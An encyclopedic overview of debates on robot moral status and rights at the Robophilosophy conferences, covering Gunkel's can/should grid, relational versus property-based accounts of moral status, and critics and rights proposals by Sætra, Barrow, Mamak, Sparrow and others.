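# Robot moral status and rights at the Robophilosophy conferences

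## The conference series and the question of robot rights

Robophilosophy is a biennial series of academic conferences on the philosophy of social robots, meaning robots designed to interact with people in ways that people experience as social. Johanna Seibt, Marco Nørskov and a small group of colleagues at Aarhus University in Denmark held the first meeting in August 2014. Later meetings took place in Aarhus (2016 and 2024), Vienna (2018), Helsinki (2022) and Dublin (August 2026), and online in 2020. Robot rights have been on the agenda since the first meeting, mostly because David Gunkel, a philosopher of technology at Northern Illinois University, kept raising the subject.

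The founders described their subject as "philosophy of, for, and by social robotics", a phrase Seibt and Nørskov repeated in their welcome to the second meeting's programme book, *Robophilosophy 2016* (Robophilosophy Conference, 2016). Philosophy *of* social robotics considers what robots mean for society. Philosophy *for* social robotics means working with engineers while they design robots. Philosophy *by* social robotics treats robots as a reason to revise philosophers' own ideas about mind, agency and social life. Robot rights fall under more than one of these. How people should treat robots is a practical question, and Gunkel has always wanted to use it to re-examine moral philosophy as well.

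The conferences are large for the humanities, typically with 80 to 120 contributions and 200 to 400 attendees. In 2024 the organisers counted 128 research talks (8 plenaries, 62 session talks and 58 workshop talks) by 174 contributors from 26 countries, with an audience of nearly 300 in person and online. Over a third of the contributors had trained in technical or scientific fields, so the philosophers' audience included some people who build robots.

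The published record leaves out part of what was presented at the meetings. Session papers often run to eight or ten pages in the proceedings, but a plenary lecture may appear only as a one-page abstract, and coverage of the workshops has varied from one meeting to the next.

### Agents, patients and rights

Suppose a care home has a knee-high robot that brings the residents water and chats with them, and one afternoon a visitor kicks it.

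The robot would be a *moral agent* if it could act rightly or wrongly and be held responsible. For example, if it passes over a resident and leaves him thirsty, it is an agent if the robot itself is to blame, and not just the manufacturer or the home. It would be a *moral patient* if the visitor's kick could wrong it. Neither status implies the other. A newborn baby, for example, is a moral patient but not a moral agent.

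*Moral status*, or moral standing, distinguishes a moral patient from a mere object. It means that how the being is treated matters for its own sake. If the only reasons not to kick the robot are the repair bill and the distress of the residents who saw it, the robot has no moral status, however good those reasons are.

A *right* is narrower. In the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld's analysis, which lawyers and philosophers have adopted, a claim held by one party corresponds to a duty that another party owes to it. If the robot has a right not to be kicked, the visitor had a duty to the robot not to kick it, and his kick wronged the robot as well as annoying its owner. Suppose instead that the manager puts up a notice forbidding kicks because repairs are expensive and frail residents find the sight upsetting. The notice may protect the robot just as well as a right would, but nobody owes the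 robot anything under it. If repairs became cheap and the residents stopped minding, the manager could take the notice down without doing the robot any injustice. *Indirect protection* here means limits of this second kind, which rest on human interests or character.

Much of what is called robot rights at these conferences is indirect protection, in which robots are protected for the sake of people. Kamil Mamak, a philosopher and lawyer, spoke in 2024 on why humanoid robots should have more rights than robot dogs. In his abstract, he argues that mistreating a human-shaped machine can degrade or harm people.

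A legislature can give legal rights to almost anything. Companies can own property and bring lawsuits, for example, though nobody supposes that a company can be hurt. The claim that robots can have rights is therefore close to trivial for legal rights, but hotly disputed for moral ones.

### Gunkel's grid

Gunkel separates the question of whether robots *can* have rights from the question of whether they *should*. Answering each with yes or no gives four positions. He set out the scheme at the Vienna meeting in a talk called "Can and Should Robots Have Rights?", which survives as a printed abstract in the Robophilosophy Conference's *Envisioning Robots in Society* (2018), the programme book for that year. With one defender for each, the positions are these:

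- Robots cannot have rights, and should not. Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk argued in 2020 that a robot is not the kind of thing to which anyone could grant rights, and that attention should go to human welfare instead. The care-home robot is a dented appliance.
- Robots can have rights, and should. Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher who gave a plenary at the 2024 meeting, has defended this with Mara Garza for possible future machines. If an artificial being had a mind like a human one in the respects that matter morally, it would deserve similar consideration. That does nothing for the care-home robot as things stand.
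- Robots can have rights, but should not. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson thinks people could build a robot to which they owed something, and that they ought not to build it.
- Robots cannot have rights, but should. Kate Darling, who works on the law and ethics of robots, has proposed legal protection for social robots by analogy with animal protection laws, even though the robots feel nothing, because of what cruelty to lifelike machines may do to people.

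Whether robots can have rights and whether they should are separate questions because, as David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century, facts about what is do not by themselves settle what ought to be done. A robot might meet every condition for having rights, and people would still have to decide whether to build more of them. A parliament may also find reasons to protect a machine that meets none of the conditions.

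The grid simplifies the views it sorts, though. Bryson is mainly advising robot designers when she says "should not", while Darling addresses her "should" to lawmakers. Darling's "rights" also look a lot like the manager's notice, backed by law. Two people in opposite corners of the grid can agree about every fact concerning the robot.

John Danaher, a legal scholar at Galway, tried to make the questions more precise on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2017). In his view, what justifies having rights must be established first, and this settles most of the matter. The interesting "can" question is then whether anyone could build, or has already built, a robot that meets the conditions for being entitled to rights, and the interesting "should" question is whether to build one. Danaher accepted that all four positions are logically possible, but on his reading the fourth is difficult to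 state, because if no robot could meet the conditions, there is no decision to make about building one. The fourth position makes sense only if "rights" means legal protections adopted for some other reason.

Danaher took his version of the "should" question to Vienna. In the printed abstract of his talk, he supposes that robots can have moral status and asks what their makers would then owe them. He draws on *procreative beneficence*, a contested principle that parents choosing among possible children have a duty to have the best one they can. Danaher argued that many objections to the principle concern technical feasibility and the burden on women, and lose much of their force when applied to robots. He acknowledged that duties to children look far stricter than duties to robots, because parents have little choice about whether their child has moral status, whereas engineers can leave it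 out. He replied that people may overstate how free engineers are and understate how free parents are, which brings the two cases closer together. The reply is interesting, but the argument needs an example of an engineer constrained in this way, and the abstract contains none.

Gunkel rejects all four positions. He starts instead from how people encounter and respond to robots, without first establishing what a robot is like inside.

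### Where the question came up

In 2014 Gunkel gave one of the nine plenaries, "The Other Question: The Issue of Robot Rights". It takes up two pages of the proceedings, according to the contents list in dblp, a computer-science bibliography. The more common question was about robots as agents. Two other plenaries, by John Sullins and Wendell Wallach, had "machine morality" and "moral machines" in their titles.

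Two plenaries addressed the question in 2016, and both survive as printed abstracts in that year's Robophilosophy Conference programme. Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology at the University of Vienna, used most of his, "Is it wrong to kick a robot?", to question the habit of sorting beings into moral categories before anyone has met them. Gunkel closed the conference with "Other Problems", which sorted the existing responses to social robots into three: treating them strictly as tools, arguing for their rights, or mixing the two. The abstract does not include the can/should grid. By 2018 he was counting four positions. The new scheme is better because it separates people who deny that robots could ever qualify for rights from people who only think it unwise to let them qualify.

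The 2018 meeting had a workshop on the subject, "Moral Status of Robots". Gunkel complained in his description of it that the question of robot rights "remains conspicuously absent or at least marginalized" compared with the work on robots and responsibility. He discussed the question for two hours with Coeckelbergh, Danaher and Anne Gerdes, who teaches ethics and technology at the University of Southern Denmark. Gerdes, the sceptic of the four, worried that an emphasis on relations would crowd out the facts about what robots are.

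According to dblp's contents list for *Robophilosophy 2018*, the proceedings include neither a description of the workshop nor any of its four talks, so anyone citing the Vienna debate is citing abstracts written before it took place. Other workshops from that year are also missing, including a panel on whether AI ethics needs machine consciousness, so there is no sign that the editors singled this one out.

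In 2020, Gunkel organised a workshop called "Should Robots Have Standing? The Moral and Legal Status of Social Robots". dblp's *Robophilosophy 2020* lists it at pages 553 to 581 of the proceedings, with an introduction and five papers of three to seven pages each. Gunkel and Gerdes each wrote about rights for social robots, and Joshua Gellers proposed an ecological framework for the question. The other two papers, one on how people explain a robot's behaviour and one on autonomous vehicles as accidental moral machines, are more about agency than rights.

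In June 2022 Gerdes, Coeckelbergh and Gunkel published fifteen papers under the same title as a special collection in a robotics journal. The collection is a successor to the workshop but probably not its record, although the contributors overlap. Two of the three editors had written for the workshop, as had Autumn and Chad Edwards, who contributed to both on nearly the same topic, whether people attribute a robot's behaviour to its personality or to its situation. Three more contributors to the collection had papers elsewhere in the 2020 proceedings. However, the remaining workshop authors, Gellers and Martin Cunneen, have nothing in the collection, and the editors do not mention the workshop in their introduction. They trace the title to Christopher Stone's *Should Trees Have Standing?*, a work on legal rights for natural objects, and open with a 2016 European Parliament draft that raised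 the possibility of "electronic persons".

The collection also covers a broader range of topics. Five papers concern legal personality, two survey public opinion, three deal with suffering and punishment, and five discuss relational ethics, including one in which Henrik Skaug Sætra argues against the relational approach.

The Robophilosophy Conference (2022) in Helsinki took social institutions as its theme and included more than fifty research papers in twenty sessions. The organisers wanted to know what happens to legal systems, public services and healthcare when artificial social actors join them.

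Two years later, in the Robophilosophy Conference's *Call for Papers* for Aarhus, the organisers predicted that AI-driven robots would make people more inclined to credit machines with the capacities that matter for moral status. The Robophilosophy Conference (2024) had a session on "Responsibility and Moral Standing", a workshop on "Robots as People", and a new workshop from Gunkel. His description of the new workshop, on the Robophilosophy Conference's *Robot Rights* page, differs in tone from the 2018 complaint. He wrote that the tendency to see minds in robots "not only will but is already necessitating" practical solutions about their status and rights. This is a claim about how people react to robots, so a sceptic could accept it and still deny that any robot has a moral claim on anyone.

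The Robophilosophy Conference (2026) would accept only papers on one of eight main topics. Under the fourth, the status of artificial social agents, the organisers listed both the moral standing of such agents and "Agentive AI and the debate about robot rights". On the conference's home page, *Connected Futures* (2026), they also asked what responsibilities people bear toward the artificial agents they create. The plenary speakers named beforehand in a blog post, *The Discipline of Animal-Machine Interaction* (2026), included the philosopher Shannon Vallor and the psychologist Bertram Malle, but neither Gunkel nor Coeckelbergh. A later post on the same blog, *The Red Attraction Effect* (2026), gave late 2026 as the expected date for the proceedings. The record of the Dublin conference on this question so far consists of topics and programme entries, without any papers.

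### Who set the agenda

Some participants in the robot rights debate also helped run the conferences. Coeckelbergh organised the 2018 conference with Janina Loh and Michael Funk, in partnership with Seibt and Nørskov, and co-edited its proceedings. Gunkel and Mamak sat on the 2022 programme committee, and Mamak spoke at Gunkel's workshop in 2024. Looking back that year over ten years of the series, the Aarhus founders said the field had made genuine progress by rejecting the traditional division of the world into conscious subjects and mere objects, and they named robot rights among the practical issues where this had helped.

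The hosts still invited opponents of robot rights. Bryson gave a 75-minute keynote on the last morning in Vienna, "The Moral, Legal, and Economic Hazard of Anthropomorphising Robots and AI". Anthropomorphising means attributing human capacities to something that lacks them. She had also spoken two days earlier on the machine-consciousness panel, but not at the moral status workshop that same afternoon, so she was never scheduled to debate rights on a panel with Gunkel and Coeckelbergh. Gerdes presented the objections at that workshop, returned for the 2020 workshop, and then edited the 2022 collection with Gunkel and Coeckelbergh, whom she had criticised.

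Critics were heard, but advocates of a relational approach more often chose the wording of the question. The published proceedings also cover the Vienna exchange unevenly, with one page for Bryson's keynote and none for the workshop.

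## Relational accounts of moral status and their critics

To decide whether the care-home robot has moral status, most philosophers would name a property that is enough for moral status, such as the capacity to suffer, check whether the robot has it, and draw the conclusion. Coeckelbergh called this the "properties approach" in his 2012 book *Growing Moral Relations*, and Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2026) still use his three steps to describe the standard view. The standard view is a *property-based account*, on which moral status depends on what a being is like. On a *relational account*, moral status arises in how beings encounter and respond to one another, and nobody can establish it beforehand by listing properties.

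### The case against properties

The relational argument begins with philosophers' disagreement over which properties confer moral status. Nicholas Barrow's *Thinking unwise*, a full paper critical of Gunkel, fairly describes Gunkel's version of the argument. Philosophers have proposed sentience, consciousness, autonomy and other properties, and two who choose the same word may not mean the same thing by it. Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders, for example, count a system as autonomous if it can change its state without responding directly to an interaction. Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä also require it to perceive its surroundings and learn from experience. A care-home robot that returns to its charger every midnight might be autonomous under the first definition but not the second.

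This shows that property-based accounts are unfinished, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. The disagreement also matters less for existing robots than it first appears. Someone who bases moral status on sentience and someone who bases it on consciousness reach the same conclusion about a machine that carries water and makes small talk.

The next premise is that nobody can verify important properties such as pain and consciousness in another being, even another person. In a 2010 passage quoted in Sætra's *Challenging the Neo-Anthropocentric Relational Approach to Robot Rights* (2021), Coeckelbergh responds by dropping the requirement for certain knowledge of a being's real features. He would rely instead on how those features appear to people within a particular relation and the society around it.

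But a property theorist does not need certainty. A vet treats a dog's pain on the evidence of its nerves, its behaviour and its kinship with other animals that feel pain. The evidence for robots is much weaker, as defenders of robot rights admit. In the Robophilosophy Conference's 2024 workshop programme, the philosopher Kęstutis Mosakas argued that intelligent robots could in theory acquire even human rights, but granted that their unfamiliar internal architecture would make it hard to tell real rights-holders from "robotic moral zombies". This is a serious problem for finding out who has moral status, but it does not settle what moral status is. A cautious person could respond by giving doubtful cases the benefit of the doubt.

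Gunkel's moral objection to distance is that humans draw up the criteria, mostly from their own capacities, and then act as "both judge and jury" over everyone else. They decide who counts before meeting any of the candidates. This is the strongest of the four premises, because criteria such as reason have been used to exclude people and animals. But Jeremy Bentham appealed to a property, the capacity to suffer, to include animals. And slaveholders lived for generations beside the people they enslaved, yet most of them learned little from the encounter.

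The last premise is that people already decide moral standing through their encounters with others. A family that names, houses and pets an animal will treat it quite differently from a farm animal with the same capacities. Soldiers held a funeral for a military robot they had named Boomer and gave it two medals, an honour that other robots of the same model did not receive. The premise is hard to dispute as a description of how people behave. But Gunkel himself relies on Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" when he separates whether robots can have rights from whether they should. By the same reasoning, the soldiers' grief does not settle whether anyone owed Boomer a funeral.

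Relational theorists conclude from these premises that ethics should begin with the encounter. This could mean that philosophers should look at how people and robots interact before sorting them into categories. The premises support this modest claim reasonably well, and a property theorist could accept it. The conclusion could also mean that moral status consists only in what happens in encounters, a more ambitious claim that the premises do not come close to establishing. Much of the argument at these conferences depends on which claim an author is defending, and authors do not always make this clear.

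### Gunkel and Coeckelbergh

Gunkel takes his starting point from Emmanuel Levinas, a twentieth-century French philosopher who held that ethics comes before any theory of what exists. For Levinas, meeting another person face to face makes a demand on me before I have worked out who or what the person is. In a passage quoted by Mamak (2021), in *Whether to Save a Robot or a Human*, Gunkel makes moral status depend on how the other "supervenes before us" and how we decide to respond, and not on what the other is in its essence. ("Supervenes" means something like "turns up" here, and not the technical relation that analytic philosophers use the word for.)

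Levinas had only human beings in mind. Gunkel deliberately departs from him, writing that "anything might take on a face". He therefore asks how people ought to respond to a robot before asking what it is, the reverse of a property theorist's order.

Coeckelbergh pays more attention to the setting of the encounter. Mamak writes that Coeckelbergh expects the status of AI systems to depend on their place in social life, language and culture. For example, a resident who calls the robot "he" and saves it a chair is helping to give it a standing, in ways she learned from the people around her. In the section of his 2010 article headed *Towards a social-relational approach*, Coeckelbergh adds that moral consideration varies between societies and over time, which the term "moral status" tends to hide. He also insists that people can and must criticise these variations, so he is not claiming that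 whatever a society does is right.

Lima, Zhunis and colleagues (2021), in *On the Social-Relational Moral Standing of AI*, distinguish Gunkel's and Coeckelbergh's theories by where the value comes from. They read Gunkel as giving robots standing directly, through the response to a robotic other, and Coeckelbergh as giving it indirectly, because humans matter and value robots. This reading of Coeckelbergh makes his view sound close to indirect protection. It fits his conference talks badly, because there he mostly objects to asking about status in the first place.

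The two have also disagreed in print. In a review of Gunkel's *The Machine Question*, Coeckelbergh observed that Gunkel wants to end human domination over the question of who has moral standing, but "thinks that it is up to us to decide".

### The kicked robot

In the abstract of his 2016 plenary, *Is It Wrong to Kick a Robot?*, Coeckelbergh starts from the puzzle that some robots seem to invite empathy and others abuse, although their designers made all of them as machines. He proposes to use well-known moral theories to address the questions this raises, and then to examine the theories' assumptions.

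Drawing on Levinas and Jacques Derrida, he writes of "the violence that is done by theory and classification". He wants moral attention to move to "the encounter, the visit, and the collaboration", and he thinks philosophers should sometimes put their theories aside and learn from anthropologists and artists. He says it is sometimes best to postpone moral judgement until people know more about what is happening, but adds that this does not make everything acceptable. The abstract contains no answer to the question in its title.

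Someone who followed this advice in the care home would ask what the visitor thought he was kicking, what the residents call the robot, and whether they had quarrelled with him before. These are good questions that a philosopher who went straight to sentience would miss. But the manager has to decide by the evening whether to let the visitor back in, and putting off the judgement amounts to deciding in his favour. Some situations also require classification. If the visitor knocks over the robot and a resident together, the nurse should know at once which of them to help, and nobody would accuse her of violence for having classified them beforehand.

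### Sophia

Two years later Coeckelbergh applied his approach to Sophia, a humanoid robot built by Hanson Robotics that can hold scripted or partly scripted conversations. Saudi Arabia announced in October 2017 that it had made Sophia a citizen. In his talk, whose abstract appears in Aarhus University's *Workshop 11 Speakers*, Coeckelbergh asks whether a relational approach means giving rights to robots such as Sophia, and answers that it does not.

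Part of the reason is that talk of rights already assumes the properties approach, under which people tend to judge from a distance. A relational approach also discourages general answers given apart from the situation and the encounter. In his previous Robophilosophy talk, Coeckelbergh had proposed a precautionary rule, presumably that people should lean towards moral consideration when they are unsure. He now limits it to a default attitude in cases of doubt, and about Sophia he writes, "There is no real doubt regarding its status." He is interested in how a culture builds meanings around such a machine, and how much of that it does with words, of which "citizen" would be an obvious example.

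The conclusion is sensible, but it causes trouble for the theory, whichever way the lack of doubt is understood. If Coeckelbergh means that Sophia plainly cannot feel or understand anything, then a judgement about her properties has decided the case before anyone encounters her. If he means that people have no doubt about how to respond to her, this was not obviously true in 2018, when a state had just called her a citizen and philosophers were holding workshops about her. The first reading is more natural. It suggests that properties still decide the easy cases in Coeckelbergh's theory, and that relations matter only when nobody can tell what the properties are. That would be a respectable position, but much closer to a property-based account with a precautionary rule than the rest of the abstract suggests.

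### Facts about robots, and responses to them

Gerdes pressed on this point at the same workshop, in an abstract directed at Gunkel, whom she reads as advising people to skip discussions of what robots really are and look instead at how they appear. She argues that letting relations trump facts in this way puts at risk both an understanding of why relations between humans are unique and the effort to spread *computational thinking*, roughly the ability to reason about problems and machines as a computer scientist would. She does not develop either point in the abstract, but the care home illustrates both. A resident who chats with a nurse can hurt her feelings or earn her gratitude, and the nurse can let him down. None of that is true of the robot, and a resident who knew how it produced its sentences would be less likely to think otherwise.

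The relational approach can treat these as different relations, but the best explanation of the difference is that the nurse has feelings and the robot has none. Gerdes's objection therefore works better against the ambitious reading of the relational argument than against the modest one.

Miriam Gorr made a more technical objection at the Helsinki meeting, in *How We Respond to Robots and Whether It Matters Morally* (2023). In the abstract, she argues that Coeckelbergh, Danaher and the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow all hold *response-dependence* accounts of moral status, on which a being matters morally because people respond to it in certain ways. Being funny is a familiar example of response-dependence, since a joke is funny only because suitable people are amused by it. Gorr counts three major problems with such accounts of moral status, which the abstract does not name. She concludes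 that response-dependence is unsuitable for explaining moral status and faces more problems than the capacity-based approach.

One difficulty, which may or may not be among her three, is that a response-dependence account seems to put the explanation the wrong way round. People should pity a kicked dog because the kick hurt it, and the kick would have hurt just as much if nobody had pitied it. A defender can reply that the response that counts is the one people *would* have if they were attentive and well informed. But that raises the question of what attentive people notice, and in the dog's case it is the pain.

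Sparrow is on Gorr's list because of his "Turing Triage Test", a thought experiment about when machines would become persons. Sparrow counts something as a person if killing it would be at least as wrong as killing an ordinary, healthy adult. In the test, a hospital is losing power and an administrator can save either a patient or an artificial intelligence. The machine is a person once this choice is the same kind of moral dilemma as a choice between two patients. The test depends heavily on how the choice strikes people, so the label fits fairly well.

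The relational label fits Danaher less comfortably. His *ethical behaviourism* holds that observable behaviour is enough to ground moral duties, whatever goes on inside. If a robot consistently behaved like a being that people already accept as a moral patient, they should treat it as one too. *What Matters for Moral Status* defends this view against the philosopher Henry Shevlin, who looks for cognitive as well as behavioural equivalence. A robot that behaved like a dog in every way, including yelping and limping when kicked, would satisfy Danaher. Shevlin would also want evidence that the processing behind the yelp resembled a dog's.

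A robot's behaviour, though, is a fact about the robot, not about anyone's response to it. If another robot of the same model behaved identically to Boomer but had never met the soldiers, Danaher would have to treat the two alike, while a relational account could treat them differently. Barrow therefore seems right to put behaviourists and relationists in separate groups. Behaviourism also has its own weakness. A dog limps because its leg hurts, but a robot may limp because an engineer thought a limp would be endearing, and anyone who knew this should give the robot's limp less weight as evidence of pain.

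### Human judges

In a full journal paper that later appeared in the 2022 collection, Sætra argues that if moral status depends on responses, only human responses count. He borrows a distinction from environmental ethics. In *ethical anthropocentrism*, humans are the only beings that matter morally, or nearly so. In *axiological anthropocentrism*, other things can matter too, but only because humans find value in them. Sætra thinks that relational authors avoid the first but are committed to the second. He points out that Gunkel had dismissed Darling's proposal to protect social robots as thoroughly anthropocentric because it ultimately depended on how "we" see things. The same is true of Gunkel's own theory, which doesn't consider what, if anything, goes on in the robot during the supposed relation. Relational ethicists who write about animals, by contrast, usually expect some mutuality.

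Sætra also argues that relational accounts still depend on properties, because how people relate to a thing depends on what it is like. His example is Paro, a robotic seal. If only actual relations count, a person who grows fond of one Paro has duties to that Paro and to no other. If potential relations count, those duties extend to every Paro, but the potential to win people's affection is a property, so the relational account has become a property-based one.

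Relationalists can partly answer this objection. I befriended my friend because of her sense of humour, but my duties to her come from the friendship, not from her humour. This answer only helps the version of the view that relies on actual relations. Gellers, who holds a relational view himself, has conceded that it needs to keep some role for properties.

Sætra's remaining objection is about edge cases. People form attachments to dolls, computers and security blankets, and the castaway in the film *Cast Away* befriends a volleyball. If the person's own feeling is enough to confer moral standing, the volleyball has it. Otherwise someone has to decide which relationships count, and the theory does not specify who or by what test. Sætra allows that people may be unable to avoid judging value from a human point of view, and he objects mainly to relational authors' claim to have left anthropocentrism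 behind. He suggests that they accept a weak form of it and defend it.

Barrow goes further and argues that the approach cannot guide action. Moral status is supposed to give everyone, including strangers, a reason to treat a being well. He asks how the owner of Jibo, a home robot marketed as something between an appliance and a family member, could condemn a stranger with no relationship to either of them for mistreating it. The same problem arises in the care home, where the visitor who kicked the robot is the only person in the room with no bond to it. If status comes only from actual bonds, he is the hardest person there to accuse of wronging it.

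Barrow concludes from this that the relational approach collapses into extreme moral relativism, on which no moral judgement is objectively correct. This does not follow, because parents have duties to their children that strangers do not have, and this can be an objective truth that the strangers recognise as well. But Barrow does show that duties of this kind are a poor substitute for moral status, which is a serious problem for the theory in itself.

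Gunkel answers the charge of relativism with ethical pluralism, a middle position between relativism and a single absolute standard. Barrow, following Mosakas, finds this answer undeveloped. Pluralists normally accept several basic moral values, but Gunkel rejects any criteria fixed before the encounter. He would need to explain how two people with conflicting responses to the same robot could find out which of them was mistaken.

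### The turn to pragmatism

At the 2024 workshop, Autumn Edwards and Gunkel tried a different foundation: American pragmatism, the tradition of Charles Peirce, William James and John Dewey, and later of Richard Rorty and Cornel West. In their abstract in the Robophilosophy Conference programme, they are drawn to its readiness to settle interminable philosophical disputes by looking at practice, and to its drive to make things better. They link its emphasis on relations and social context to the relational turn. They are also intrigued by how pragmatists merge truth with goodness, which blurs the line between "is" and "ought", and they ask what would be practically favourable to think and do about robots.

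Pragmatism could help with some of the objections. If the test is whether a way of treating robots improves matters, nobody has to grant standing to a volleyball, because doing so would improve nothing. The care home manager could decide whether to forbid people to kick the robots by comparing how the residents fare with and without such a rule. To that extent, pragmatism offers the guidance that Barrow found missing.

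It does not address Sætra's main complaint, and probably makes the problem worse. "Favourable" has to mean favourable to someone, and unless robots have interests, that means humans. The rule against kicking would then protect robots only indirectly, which is the kind of proposal Gunkel criticised Darling for making. Blurring truth and goodness would also give Gerdes, who already fears that facts will be disregarded, even more reason to worry. Blurring "is" and "ought" is hard to reconcile with Gunkel's own can/should grid. The abstract raises some of these issues, including the contingency of truth, but only as questions.

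*The Moral Status of Social Robots* (Showler, 2024) takes a pragmatist approach. It describes the dispute between property-based and relational accounts as an impasse and considers how people might combine the two in practice. With such a combination, the care-home staff could study how residents live with the robot and still ask whether it can feel a kick.

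## Which rights, and for whose sake

The care-home manager's ban on kicking the robot could be for the robot's sake, for the residents' sake, or because clear rules make the home easier to run. She might word the notice the same way in each case, but a rule for the robot's sake should also apply at night in an empty corridor. Most of the specific rights that speakers have proposed at the Robophilosophy conferences are for people's sake, and several would have no purpose if mistreating robots turned out not to harm people.

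### For the robot's sake

In his abstract in the 2024 Robophilosophy Conference programme, Mosakas claims that, on certain plausible assumptions, intelligent robots could acquire human rights. His conclusion depends largely on why people have those rights. If people have them because they belong to the human species, no robot will ever qualify, however clever or sensitive it is. If people have them because they can reason and pursue their own purposes, a robot that did the same would qualify, but a newborn baby would not, which a defender of that view would have to account for.

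Mosakas also mentions advocates who expect artificial "suprapersons" with stronger rights than humans have, a prospect that understandably alarms people. Fasel, in *Robot Rights without Human Frights*, accepts that robot rights could erode human ones, and says the main threat comes from basing an AI's entitlements on its individual characteristics. Such erosion could happen if greater capacities brought greater rights, because a sufficiently capable machine would then outrank every human, and people with severe cognitive disabilities would come last.

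Mosakas's worry about recognising a genuine rights-holder also arises in practical work outside the conference series. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, Robert Long, Patrick Butlin and colleagues (2024) recommend that AI companies start assessing their systems for consciousness and robust agency, partly by adapting a method that researchers use on animals. They think it is a serious mistake either to care for systems that don't matter morally or to neglect systems that do. The method may transfer badly to social robots, though, because they, unlike animals, can be designed to look hurt.

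Danaher's 2018 question, what makers would owe to robots with moral status, assumes that someone has solved this problem. Even then, a duty to build the best possible robot would not give any robot a right. If an engineer chooses a design for an anxious robot over one for a content robot, the anxious robot can hardly complain about her choice, because the other design would have produced a different robot. Philosophers call this the *non-identity problem*, and it arises for children too. Robots' rights would have to concern what happens to them once they exist, such as whether an owner may wipe their memories.

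### Humanoids and robot dogs

At the 2022 meeting, Cindy Friedman proposed *negative rights* for robots, meaning rights to non-interference, such as freedom from violence and discrimination. In the printed abstract, she argues that people relate to humanoid robots in a human-like way, so treating the robots immorally could damage people's moral fibre, or society's. She leaves open whether robots might one day deserve the same rights for their own sakes.

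Mamak thinks the strength of a robot's legal protection should depend on its shape. Suppose two robots have the same processor, sensors and software, and neither feels anything, but one is built like a person and the other like a dog. On a property-based account they have the same moral status, so a law that favoured one of them would look arbitrary. Mamak thinks the law should favour the humanoid, because its human shape places extra burdens on the people who deal with it. The abstract gives no example, but one would be a man attacking the humanoid with a baseball bat in a park. A passer-by may briefly believe he is watching a murder, and a child may have nightmares about it. If the man attacks the robot dog instead, the passer-by is less likely to call an ambulance, though the owner loses just as much money.

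A doglike shape also has some effect on how people respond to a robot. Sparrow (2020), in *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots*, describes the response to a 2015 video in which a man kicks Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, to show that it can keep its balance. Many viewers wrote that they felt sorry for Spot or that the kick was cruel. Mamak can accept this, since he only needs humanoid robots to have the stronger case for protection, but he would then have to say how much protection robot dogs get.

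His stated reason changed slightly between the programme and the proceedings. In the programme, he wrote that mistreating humanoid robots could be degrading for humans. In the abstract of the published paper, *Humanoid Robots Should Have More Rights than Robodogs* (2025), he calls it dangerous instead. The claims differ because researchers can test whether something is dangerous, and people can degrade themselves in private without endangering anyone.

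Either reason also counts against making humanoids. If a human shape burdens the people around it, a legislator could discourage that shape instead of punishing people who attack the robots. Mamak's rule would encourage it, because a manufacturer could get stronger legal protection for its product by giving it a face.

Robots may also warrant special treatment for reasons other than their shape. At Helsinki in 2022, Mamak discussed attacks on police robots. Anyone who disables a bomb-disposal robot may endanger the officers relying on it, whatever it looks like. But a law that covered every police robot would also protect a surveillance robot from the people it watches.

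### Cruelty and kindness

Friedman and Mamak rely at least partly on what Sparrow calls the "cruel habits" argument, that people who mistreat robots will go on to mistreat other people. Sparrow traces it to Kant, who thought that animals have no moral status but that people who are insensitive to their suffering are more likely to behave badly towards humans. The argument requires evidence that simulated cruelty leads to real cruelty. Sparrow compares the debate to the long dispute over violent video games and pornography, in which two camps of researchers reject each other's conclusions. He suspects that representations do influence behaviour, since companies would be unlikely to pay for advertising otherwise, but he advises critics of robot abuse not to base their case on that claim.

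Sparrow's own case, set out in a full paper, rests on *virtue ethics*, a tradition going back to Aristotle that judges actions by the character they express. He imagines a man with two robot butlers, one white and one black. The man speaks politely to the white one but swears at the black one and sometimes beats it. Sparrow suspects many people would call this racist and wrong, and in his view they can judge it without knowing how the man treats other people. The example also helps explain Friedman's freedom from discrimination, which otherwise seems an odd right for a machine to need.

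Sparrow denies that kindness works in the same way. In his view, someone who pats a robot dog every day and speaks to it gently has done nothing admirable. One reason he gives is that people judge failed attempts to harm and to help differently. A bungled murder attempt is nearly as bad as murder, but someone who hopelessly bungles an attempt to help makes others doubt that he meant to help. Sparrow also follows Aristotle in holding that every virtue requires *practical wisdom*, which includes knowing how the world works, and a wise person knows that a robot cannot benefit from kindness. Vice does not require this wisdom. Sparrow allows an exception for anyone who reasonably mistakes a robot for a real animal. He would also give credit to a person whose concern for dogs makes her wince when someone kicks a robot dog.

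In a 2018 abstract on Aarhus University's workshop page, Coeckelbergh suggested that his relational approach could take the form of a "very non-Aristotelian" virtue ethics. He answered Sparrow at length in *Does kindness towards robots lead to virtue?* (2021), objecting that vice also requires knowledge, because a person who has no idea that he is doing wrong is not vicious. If ignorance prevents kindness from being a virtue, it should also prevent cruelty from being a vice.

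This is a fair objection to Sparrow's argument from practical wisdom, but it doesn't remove the asymmetry. The man who beats his robot butler and the woman who pats her robot dog may both know that they are dealing with machines. But kindness aims at somebody's good, and here there is nobody to receive it, while cruelty can consist in enjoying the thought of suffering. Sparrow could defend the asymmetry on this basis without the claim about wisdom.

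Coeckelbergh also compares kindness to robots with a pilot's training in a simulator, which produces real skill. Sparrow had already conceded most of this point, since he denies that patting the robot is kindness but does not deny that the practice could make someone kinder. Near the end, however, he writes that "our dreams of virtue cannot make us virtuous", which seems to withdraw the concession, and Coeckelbergh is right to attack that sentence.

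Coeckelbergh also objects that Sparrow, by asking whether the robot can benefit, brings back the question of the robot's properties, which virtue ethics was meant to make unnecessary. He asks who decides what the robot really is, given that companies already sell such machines as friends. That is a good political question, but a robot does not become able to enjoy being patted because a company calls it a friend.

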